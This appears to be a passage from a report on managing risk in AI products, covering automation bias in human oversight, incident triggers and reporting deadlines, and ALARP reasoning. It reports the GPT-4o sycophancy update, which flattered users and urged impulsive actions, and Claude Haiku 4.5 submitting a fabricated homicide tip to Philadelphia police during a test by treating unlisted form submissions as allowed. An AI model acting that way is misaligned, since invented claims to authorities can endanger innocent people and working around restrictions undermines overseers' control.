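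These figures come from one automated judge, GPT-5.4, which also scored GPT-5.5, a model from the same family. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the judge's scoring of the conversations. The simulated users were all Singaporean, and companies have updated their models since the summer. Still, the gap between Grok and Claude is so wide that it is hard to attribute to a quirk of the judge.

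The low-mood chatbot therefore needs its second metric, for harmful assistance, alongside the 0.2%. The handover should also stop the ordinary conversation, and the company should test what happens in the ten messages after the alarm.

### When a person checks the machine

Human oversight may be a weaker mitigation than a provider expects, because evidence suggests that people catch errors less reliably when overseeing an AI system than when working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced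 ones.

The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these percentages won't carry over directly to a real clinic. But they show how wrong an estimate can be. Suppose the X-ray software marks 39 scans with tumours as normal. A second doctor who catches 80% of tumours unaided would leave 8 of these patients undiagnosed. If seeing the "normal" mark lowers the doctor's detection rate to 20%, 31 would be left undiagnosed.

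Showing clinicians the AI's reasons may not protect them from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the effect. Training looks more promising, though the evidence is thin. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, who read written cases instead of images, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of being misled by the AI were about 90% lower among those with more training.

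Some results are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and its help improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another 2026 trial, in which doctors working with AI beat doctors using conventional resources but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

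These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment. When the AI is nearly always right, following it improves the average result, even if people rarely notice its mistakes. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know that average. But a provider that lists human oversight as a mitigation is claiming that people catch the mistakes, so it has to measure how often they do. The simplest way is to plant known errors in the ordinary workload and count how many the staff find.

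The chatbot's staff face a less obvious form of the same problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A clinician who reads a sample of conversations each week may skim the ones the detector didn't flag, even though any crises it missed will be among them. To test for this, the company could hide a few scripted crises among the unflagged conversations and see whether anyone notices.

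## What must happen when something goes wrong?

Even with every mitigation, the low-mood chatbot would miss about ten crises a year. A response plan tells staff what to do when they discover a missed crisis, or when an update suddenly makes the chatbot worse. It must list the signals to watch and the level of each that triggers action, and name a person who can restrict the chatbot or switch it off. It must also explain how engineers return to an earlier version, how the company helps users who have already been harmed, whom the company must notify and by when, and how it revises the risk management plan afterwards.

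### Signals and trigger levels

A trigger level must be low enough to catch real problems but high enough that staff don't learn to ignore the alarm. All the chatbot's figures here are invented.

The most obvious signal, the number of crises the chatbot misses in real conversations, is slow to reveal a problem. The chatbot has about 96 conversations a week involving suicidal intent and should miss the crisis in 0.2% of them, or roughly one every five weeks. Suppose an update pushes the miss rate back up to 2%, or about two a week. If the company acts whenever clinicians find two missed crises in the same week, it will have about one false alarm a year but only a 57% chance each week of noticing the faulty update. If it waits for three in the same week, false alarms almost disappear, but the weekly chance of noticing falls to 30%. In practice, both chances will be lower because clinicians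 won't find every missed crisis.

Scripted tests are much faster. If the company runs 1,500 varied crisis conversations every night, a failure rate of 0.2% produces about three failures and a rate of 2% about thirty. A trigger of ten failures would almost certainly catch the faulty update on the first night, with a false alarm about once every two and a half years. But these tests can't detect kinds of failure that nobody wrote into the scripts, so the company needs both signals.

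| Signal | Usual level | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,500 nightly crisis tests | 3 | 10 | Return to the previous version that night | On-call engineer |
| Missed crises in real conversations | 1 every five weeks | 2 in a week | Review both within 24 hours and restrict the chatbot if they share a cause | On-call clinician |
| Alarms from the crisis detector | About 310 a day | Under 200 or over 450 | Check the detector the same day | On-call engineer |
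| Calls to the crisis line that nobody answers | 1 a month | 2 in a night | Bring in more staff at once | Crisis line manager |
| Replies that support stopping a medicine, in 500 tests after each update | 1 | 5 | Withdraw the update | Clinical safety lead |
| Death or suicide attempt by a user | None | 1 report | Save the records and decide within four hours whether to switch off | On-call clinician |

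The number of alarms the detector raises has a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a broken detector raises no alarms, which looks the same on a dashboard as a day without problems.

### Stopping the chatbot and helping its users

The person on call overnight must be able to stop the chatbot without asking an executive. Someone could die while staff wait for permission, whereas a needless stop would only interrupt the service for a night. Restarting the chatbot should require more authority, for example a decision by the clinical safety lead after new tests.

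Switching off the chatbot's conversation also carries risks, because about 14 people a day tell it about suicidal intent, and some of them may have told nobody else. The company should keep the crisis contacts and the call line running when it does this. It can also take smaller steps, such as closing new sign-ups or leaving only the self-help exercises available.

Engineers can return to an earlier version only if they have kept all of it, including the model, its standing instructions and the detector's settings. If the chatbot runs on another company's model and the supplier has retired the old one, engineers may be unable to switch back. The supply contract should guarantee access to the previous model for a fixed period, and engineers should practise switching back before they need to.

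Going back to an earlier version protects future conversations but doesn't help a user who has already stopped taking antidepressants on the chatbot's advice. A fault that lasted three days would affect about 41,000 conversations, too many for clinicians to read. Staff could search them for mentions of medicines, have clinicians check the matches, and send affected users a plain correction with a way to reach a person. This works only if the company has recorded which version produced each reply and has permission to contact its users.

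### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The company explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model try too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

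The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran automated tests of its personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and a small share of real users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

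Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

Despite the testers' unease, the company released the update because the signals from users were positive. It later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor way to detect sycophancy because sycophantic models are good at winning users' approval, so a more sycophantic model could have scored even better.

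| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The response was fairly quick, and changing the instructions reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full withdrawal. Still, some people used the faulty version for four or five days, and OpenAI doesn't describe any effort to find and help users who had acted on that version's advice. Returning to the old version took a day because engineers had to keep the service stable, so the low-mood chatbot's plan shouldn't assume that a return "tonight" is possible without a rehearsal.

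OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

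The commitment to act on testers' judgement is the most important of these changes, since their unease was the only warning in April. But OpenAI didn't say how strong a doubt must be before it acts, or who can insist that it does. Without such rules, a manager with good A/B test results and a launch date to meet could overrule the testers again.

### Approving updates in advance

OpenAI could change GPT-4o without asking a regulator, but the maker of a medical device in the United States often needs a new FDA decision before making a significant change to the device's software. This is awkward for AI that improves through retraining. The maker can avoid some of these repeat applications by describing future updates in a predetermined change control plan, which it submits when it first applies and the FDA reviews along with the device.

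A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised a device with its plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some changes outside the plan still require a new application.

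Suppose the provider of the X-ray software expects hospitals to buy new scanners. In its plan, the provider could commit to retraining the software on scans from those machines and testing it on 2,000 tumours. The provider would release the update only if it missed no more than 5 in 100 tumours in each age group and did no worse than before on scans from the old machines. Extending the software to children would change its intended purpose, so the provider would have to apply again.

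A change plan protects patients only from the failures it tests for. If OpenAI had based one on its release tests in early 2025, the GPT-4o update might well have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. A good change plan therefore includes tests for harms unrelated to the intended improvement, and applies them to the complete update, because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined.

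### Whom to tell, and how fast

A company may have to report an incident while it is still trying to understand what happened. The table gives the main deadlines, which generally run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Market surveillance authority |
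| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Serious threat to public health | 2 days | National device authority |
| | Death or an unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days | |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | |
| US device rules, 21 CFR Part 803 | Events that need urgent action to prevent substantial harm | 5 working days | FDA |
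| | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | 30 days | |
| California's frontier law | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable public authority, such as the police |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's frontier law, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State oversight office |

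The July 2026 amendment left the AI Act's three reporting deadlines unchanged, as the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73* shows. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so reporting will probably begin in practice only then.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (*Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, Springlex's unofficial copy of the law). The word "indirectly" matters for AI that advises people. If a radiologist relies on a wrong "normal" mark and the patient dies of an untreated tumour, the death could still count as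 a serious incident even though the software didn't cause it directly.

If someone dies, the provider must report the death as soon as it suspects a causal link. A provider that waits for a coroner's verdict on a suicide would almost certainly miss the ten-day limit. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The limit also runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital learns of a death on Monday and takes a week to tell the provider, the provider could have only three days left, so its contract with the hospital should require an immediate call. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that can't reach the provider within 24 hours takes on the provider's duties under the Commission's 2025 draft guidance.

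Article 73 poses a problem for engineers who want to withdraw a faulty version quickly. The provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An emergency return to an earlier version may not count as part of an investigation, and a sensible regulator would not want a dangerous chatbot left running. The safest course is to save an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs, switch to the earlier version, and notify the authorities the same day.

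Medical devices mostly stay under their own reporting rules. If an AI device contributes to a death in the EU, the maker reports it under the Medical Device Regulation, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the Commission's draft would treat sectors such as critical infrastructure similarly where equivalent reporting duties exist. The draft doesn't cover the separate duty of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office (European Commission, 2025).

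A chatbot for low mood that the company sells as friendly conversation would probably fall outside both sets of rules. But if it counts as a consumer product, the General Product Safety Regulation requires the manufacturer to report "without undue delay" any death or serious harm to health that the product caused. In the United States, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce incident reporting for low-risk wellness products.

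The frontier laws wouldn't fill this gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers injuries that result from theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it, as well as harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. One user's suicide after a bad conversation wouldn't normally qualify.

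California does have a rule for that kind of danger. Since 1 January 2026, Senate Bill 243 has barred companies from operating a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing suicidal or self-harm content. Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the protocol's details. The low-mood chatbot would probably count as a companion because it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over time. People injured by a violation can sue.

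From July 2027, these companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could be misleading, because many referrals may be false alarms and a chatbot that missed every crisis would report zero. The low-mood chatbot's detector, for example, would produce up to 115,000 referrals a year, with only about 5,000 involving real suicidal intent. California would learn more from the number of crises each chatbot missed, but companies would have to look for those crises to count them.

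### The false tip in Philadelphia

Reporting deadlines are of little use if nobody notices the incident. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was working on an automated test in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

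Anthropic had barred Claude from destructive submissions, logging in, spending money and giving out personal details, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

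Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. By those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

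The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair for the outcome here, but it depended on luck rather than a mitigation. A believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and for 72 days nobody at Anthropic would have known to warn them.

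ChatGPT's users could see the GPT-4o fault for themselves, and OpenAI was watching their reactions. In Philadelphia, nobody had a reason to complain, so detection depended on Anthropic checking its own logs. Most of the legal deadlines don't limit how long detection takes, because they start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The nine days after Anthropic became aware would have met a 15-day limit, even though the whole delay was 81 days. A response plan should therefore set a deadline for detection too, for example by requiring that every form a model submits to an outside website be reviewed within 24 hours.

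Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training so that models are less likely to work around restrictions. The incident happened during a test of a model that customers could already use, so a response plan has to cover the company's own experiments as well as its product.

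### Changing the plan afterwards

After an incident, the company should ask which part of the plan should have prevented it or caught it sooner. Anthropic would add harmless-looking forms to its list of hazards, and OpenAI added a test for sycophancy. For the low-mood chatbot, the clinical safety lead would give each change an owner and a date. The lead would also record in the risk management file whether the trigger worked and how long the response took.

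The company also has to revisit its estimates. It expected 0.1 deaths a year after mitigation. If a missed crisis contributed to a death in the first year, that estimate could still be right, because it implies about a 10% chance of at least one death in a year. But a year with exactly one death is about four times as likely if the true rate is 1 death a year as it is if the rate is 0.1. The company should therefore raise its estimate and use the criteria it set before release to decide again whether it can accept the risk.

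## When is the remaining risk acceptable?

A company can estimate how much risk remains, but whether people should have to live with it also depends on what they gain, what they would use otherwise, and what else the company could reasonably do. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes three basic criteria that regulators use. They can set a maximum risk for every individual, whatever the benefits, compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, or require state-of-the-art protection in all circumstances.

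Used alone, a maximum risk level can force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, a cost comparison puts no upper limit on risk, and requiring the state of the art would mean furniture factories had to be as clean as factories that produce medicines. HSE therefore combines the three.

### A fixed limit on the risk of death

HSE sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Above the limit, a company must act "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the risk to the public is tolerable if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. At or below 1 in a million, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable and usually asks for nothing more, although the company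 must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

The lower figure is justified because it adds very little to the risks of ordinary life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of death is about 1 in 100 per year, and electricity alone carries a risk of around 1 in a million. The upper figure is harder to apply to new products because HSE derived it from the activities that are most difficult to control. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. It describes all these figures as guidelines, and no law applies them to chatbots.

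In the invented example of the low-mood chatbot, mitigation reduces the risk from 1 in 100,000 users per year to 1 in a million, which moves it from the middle of the tolerable range to the edge of the broadly acceptable range. But this result depends on P2, the probability that a missed crisis contributes to a death. Clinicians could only guess at P2, and their guess was 1%. If it is 10%, the risk after mitigation is 1 in 100,000 again.

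The average also hides who bears the risk. Suppose that all 5,000 conversations involving suicidal intent come from 1,000 of the 100,000 users.

| Estimate | Risk per year, averaged over all users | Risk per year, averaged over users in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation, P2 = 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After mitigation, P2 = 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After mitigation, P2 = 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

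For users in crisis, the remaining risk from the finished chatbot is at the upper limit under the central estimate and ten times that limit under the cautious estimate.

HSE had a similar problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which was below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and putting their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement even though the average risk was low.

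The chatbot differs from gas in one important way. A faulty boiler endangers someone who was otherwise safe, whereas people in a suicidal crisis are already in danger when the chatbot fails to help them. Whether the chatbot adds to their risk depends on what they would have done without it.

### ALARP and the price of another safeguard

The principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) compares the cost of each further safeguard with its benefit, but favours safety. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's 1949 definition, under which the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can leave a measure out only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". A safeguard that costs twice as much as the harm it prevents may therefore still be compulsory. According to a judgment that HSE quotes, cost also carries less weight as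 the risk grows.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a calculation. The company divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it prevents, and can leave the measure out if the result is above a "disproportion factor". The factor starts at 1 and rises with the risk. HSE sets no standard value, but it considers a factor above 10 unlikely in its example of an explosion at a chemical plant.

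In the checklist, the value of preventing a death is £1,336,800, in 2003 prices. A company should replace this with the current figure from the *TAG data book*, the British government's collection of values for appraising transport schemes. The figure is for comparing safety measures across a population. HSE says it isn't the value that society or a court would put on a real person's life.

The chatbot's mitigations avoid 0.9 deaths a year, which is worth about £1.2 million at the 2003 value. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to £12 million a year on them. It should still test each measure separately, because a cheap and effective measure can make an expensive one look worthwhile when the two are assessed together. The table shows these separate tests with invented costs, and includes two measures the company hasn't yet taken.

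| Measure | Deaths avoided per year | Value | Cost per year | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower purpose | 0.4 | £535,000 | £100,000 | 0.2 |
| Crisis detector and handover | 0.5 | £668,000 | £1.5 million | 2.2 |
| Second, independent detector | 0.05 | £67,000 | £200,000 | 3 |
| Clinicians watching every conversation live | Up to 0.1 | £134,000 | £50 million | 374 |

Narrowing the purpose saves more than it costs. The first detector costs about twice the value of preventing the deaths it would avert, but ALARP would probably still require it. HSE doesn't let companies use a cost calculation to avoid established good practice, so the company would have even less excuse for omitting a crisis detector if they became standard. Live clinicians are far too expensive under any plausible disproportion factor.

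The second detector is the difficult case because the company could leave it out with a disproportion factor of 2 but not with a factor of 5. HSE advises that if an input could be wrong by a factor of three or more, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that isn't a convincing reason to reject a measure. P2 could be wrong by a factor of ten, and if it is 10%, the ratio for the second detector falls from 3 to 0.3. The company therefore can't reject the detector on cost, although it should check that extra false alarms don't overwhelm the crisis line. Doubling the value of a prevented death would halve every ratio and strengthen this conclusion.

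The calculation above still understates the benefit because it leaves out suicide attempts that people survive. HSE expects companies to count every injury and illness that a measure prevents.

ALARP is weakest for rare disasters. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Over the plant's 25-year life, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283, or about £93,000 with a factor of 10. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as the blind spot of expected risk, which multiplies each outcome's probability by its severity and adds up the results. An extreme harm can look minor if its probability is low enough. They argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which severity comes before probability. For the chatbot, a possible death would then call for strong safeguards even before anyone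 has agreed on P2.

### Reducing risk as far as possible

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. This definition makes the requirement less strict than it sounds next to ALARP. A surgeon's electrical cutting tool would be safer at very low power, but it would no longer work. Similarly, the chatbot's maker needn't make it refuse every conversation that mentions suicide if that would leave people without support.

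Whether manufacturers may also consider cost has been more controversial. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that the European Commission objected in 2010 to treating "as far as possible" as if it meant ALARP. ISO later clarified that European manufacturers had to reduce risks without considering cost. The organisations that certify devices then reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

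A literal reading would require live clinicians for the chatbot, because hiring them is possible. This would cost £500 per user per year, and many people with low mood would have to go without the chatbot or use a cheaper one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that the strict wording does have an advantage. A company allowed to plead cost has an incentive to exaggerate it, and a demanding rule may discourage that.

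### Benefits and alternatives

Even when a product passes the ALARP test, its benefits may not justify the risk that remains. Benefit-risk analysis is the test of whether they do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a system can fail this test even after its provider has managed the risks as well as possible.

If the chatbot reduces depression in thousands of users by as much as Therabot did in its trial, an expected 0.1 deaths a year is fairly easy to justify. If it offers only a pleasant conversation with no lasting benefit, as in the British trial of GPT-4o, even 0.1 deaths is hard to defend. A residual risk that is acceptable in a treatment can therefore be unacceptable in a companion. Yet the law is mostly stricter with treatments, which need much more evidence than companions do.

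The company can also compare the chatbot with what its users would turn to otherwise. HSE recommends comparing new hazards with similar existing ones, and its discussion of electricity shows why alternatives matter. Electricity kills people every year, but it would be a mistake to judge it only by those deaths, because it saves many more people through light, heat and life-support machines.

The result of this test depends heavily on which alternative the chatbot is compared with. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, companion apps rarely referred users in crisis to help. The low-mood chatbot, which fails to offer crisis help only 0.2% of the time, looks excellent beside them, but so would a chatbot that failed half the time. A company could therefore get almost any chatbot through the test by comparing it with the weakest rival. The low-mood chatbot compares much less well if the user would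 otherwise have phoned a sister who would have stayed the night.

It is fairer to ask people in a trial what they would have done without the chatbot, and use that mix of alternatives as the baseline. The company should also compare harms that the chatbot itself might cause, such as lost sleep or bad advice about medicines, because an excellent referral rate doesn't make up for them.

### "Judged to be acceptable"

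Article 9 of the AI Act would apply to the chatbot only if it counted as a high-risk system, for example as a medical device that needs outside certification. In that case, Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges, but Article 9 places its duties on the provider, so the provider makes the first judgement. An authority can disagree later, and the courts make the final decision.

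ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, so the provider can't apply its own risk tolerance instead. The draft European standard requires the provider to set criteria but gives no levels of acceptable risk, so it won't settle what those values allow.

Judging each hazard separately can give a different result from judging them all together, because small risks add up. Three hazards that each carry a 1 in a million risk of death are each at the edge of the broadly acceptable range, but the provider would have to justify their combined risk as tolerable.

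#### The argument over the wording

The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this requirement was unworkable. The draft had copied the phrase from medical-device law but left out the definition that protects a product's benefits. It also gave providers no clear stopping point, because they could always add another measure.

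The draft referred to the "state of the art" as a guide, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that term so vague that it was nearly circular. If it means good industry practice, the largest companies will influence how much risk everyone else has to accept. They cited Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take to keep up with OpenAI.

They preferred a reasonableness test like the one courts use in negligence cases, based on the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions, and their effect on the product's usefulness. They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise because risk managers already understand it and it favours caution.

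Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss a serious objection to this: judges find it difficult to weigh social benefits against harms, and a provider has to do so before release, with money at stake. They reply that providers should resolve doubts in favour of safety, and that regulators and affected people should help to set the criteria. This reply is convincing only if those people actually have a say. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubt that standards bodies, which consist mostly of industry insiders, have the legitimacy to make such decisions about fundamental rights.

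The final Act partly addresses their criticism. Providers must now reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. But "technically feasible" sets no limit on cost, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase would not be enough without other references to reasonableness. The European Parliament had proposed "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text omits "reasonably".

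Article 9(5) gives the provider more room than the phrase "technically feasible" suggests, because that test applies to design, such as narrowing the chatbot's purpose. Using live clinicians would be a control measure, which the provider needs only "where appropriate", and a cost of £500 per user is a good argument that this isn't appropriate.

Read literally, Article 9(3) exempts a risk from Article 9 if the provider can't reasonably reduce it, so nobody would have to judge whether that risk was acceptable. A system whose risks can't reasonably be reduced could then face less scrutiny than one whose risks can. A court would probably reject this reading, because the Act aims for a high level of protection for health and safety.

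#### What later work adds

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads "judged to be acceptable" as requiring providers to be able to explain why the remaining risks are minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh them. Teichmann believes that this amounts to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). That is a sensible reading, but Teichmann partly relies on treating "as far as possible", a phrase used elsewhere in the Act, as equivalent to ALARP. The Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices, so providers can't be sure that a court would accept it.

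Teichmann's point about the state of the art is stronger. As safety techniques improve, a provider can justify less residual risk. If a much better crisis detector becomes standard in 2030, a miss rate that was acceptable in 2028 may no longer be. The provider therefore has to reassess the risk even if its product hasn't changed.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act involves two rounds of balancing. The first weighs possible harm against the system's purpose, and the second weighs the remaining risk against the burden of regulation. Their best evidence is how the Act classifies systems. For example, it bans emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety purposes. This suggests that the Act as a whole allows for benefits, but it doesn't prove that an individual provider may count them under Article 9(5). That provision never mentions benefits, and legal scholars still disagree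 about whether a provider may do so.

### Where the calculations break down

#### Many small harms

Small harms to wellbeing can add up to more than the risk of death. Suppose the chatbot makes 1% of its 100,000 users slightly more depressed for a few days. HSE's checklist values a minor illness, with up to a week's absence and no lasting effects, at £530. The 1,000 cases would come to £530,000 a year, about four times the value of the 0.1 deaths that remain, so a company that looked only at suicide would miss most of the measured harm.

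Whether to add these harms together is an ethical question. The argument for adding them is that each bad week is real, and ignoring it because it is small would mean ignoring all 1,000. The argument against is that the person who dies loses far more than any of the others, and many people would deny that any number of bad weeks is equivalent to a death. Adding up benefits raises the same doubt, since a slightly better mood for 50,000 people might then outweigh several deaths. A company can avoid relying on either answer by setting separate limits for deaths and for lasting declines in wellbeing, and requiring the chatbot to meet both.

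#### Children and people who are already ill

Society often demands more protection for vulnerable people than the average risk would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run certain outdoor activities. The death rate had been low, and the government normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. But the public supported the change, which HSE attributes to the very high standard of care people expect from organisations responsible for the young.

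Teenagers will use the low-mood chatbot despite its age limit. A trial with adults can't show that teenagers benefit, so the company has no evidence of a benefit that could outweigh the risk to them. It should judge that risk separately, and would need a stronger age check even if the average risk across all users looked acceptable.

The 1,000 users in crisis also need their own assessment. They are the most likely to die because of a failure, but they may also gain the most from a chatbot that responds well.

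#### Benefits to some people and risks to others

The Institution of Chemical Engineers warns that one group may benefit from an activity while another is harmed. Its *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* concludes that individual preferences can't settle such conflicts and that decisions need the widest possible public support. Parliament provides the framework for major industrial hazards in Britain, but a chatbot company has no comparable mandate to decide that mildly unhappy users should benefit at the expense of suicidal ones.

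Consent solves part of this problem. Adults who know that the chatbot can miss a crisis may reasonably choose to use it, although their judgement may be poor during a crisis. Patients whose hospital uses the X-ray software usually have no such choice, and they are the ones harmed if it misses a tumour, while the hospital benefits from the radiologists' time it saves. A limit on each person's risk matters more for the X-ray software, because a large total benefit can't compensate the patient who is harmed.

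#### Rights

Suppose the chatbot misses 0.1% of crises among people writing in their first language and 1% among the tenth of users who write in a second language. The overall rate is 0.19%, just inside the 0.2% limit. Closing the gap would avoid about 0.045 deaths a year, worth £60,000 at HSE's value. If better language training costs £1 million a year, it would cost about 17 times the benefit, and the company could probably leave the gap in place under ALARP.

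Teichmann argues that systematic discrimination would probably be an unacceptable residual risk under the AI Act, because it conflicts with a fundamental right. On this view, the company can't justify missing more crises in some groups than in others by showing that equal treatment is expensive. This supports the rule in the chatbot's plan that the limit on missed crises applies to every group.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights by severity instead of converting them all into money. It is possible to put a price on rights, and they mention a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. But compensation after a violation doesn't give a company permission to violate rights whenever it is willing to pay.

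They also argue that a system's purpose can never outweigh the harm of affecting the recognised core of a fundamental right. This applies less widely than it may seem, because the law allows proportionate limits on most rights and people can disagree about where the core begins. For example, the chatbot's clinicians may read some conversations to protect users, which limits privacy for a good reason. Secretly selling those conversations to employers would be much harder to defend, even if the income helped improve safety.

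### The verdict on the chatbot

The clinical safety lead shouldn't approve the chatbot for 100,000 users yet. The central estimate of 1 in a million is at the edge of the broadly acceptable range, but a plausible change in P2 would make the estimate ten times higher, and 1,000 users bear nearly all of the risk. The lead should therefore treat the risk as tolerable at best, so the company has to justify it.

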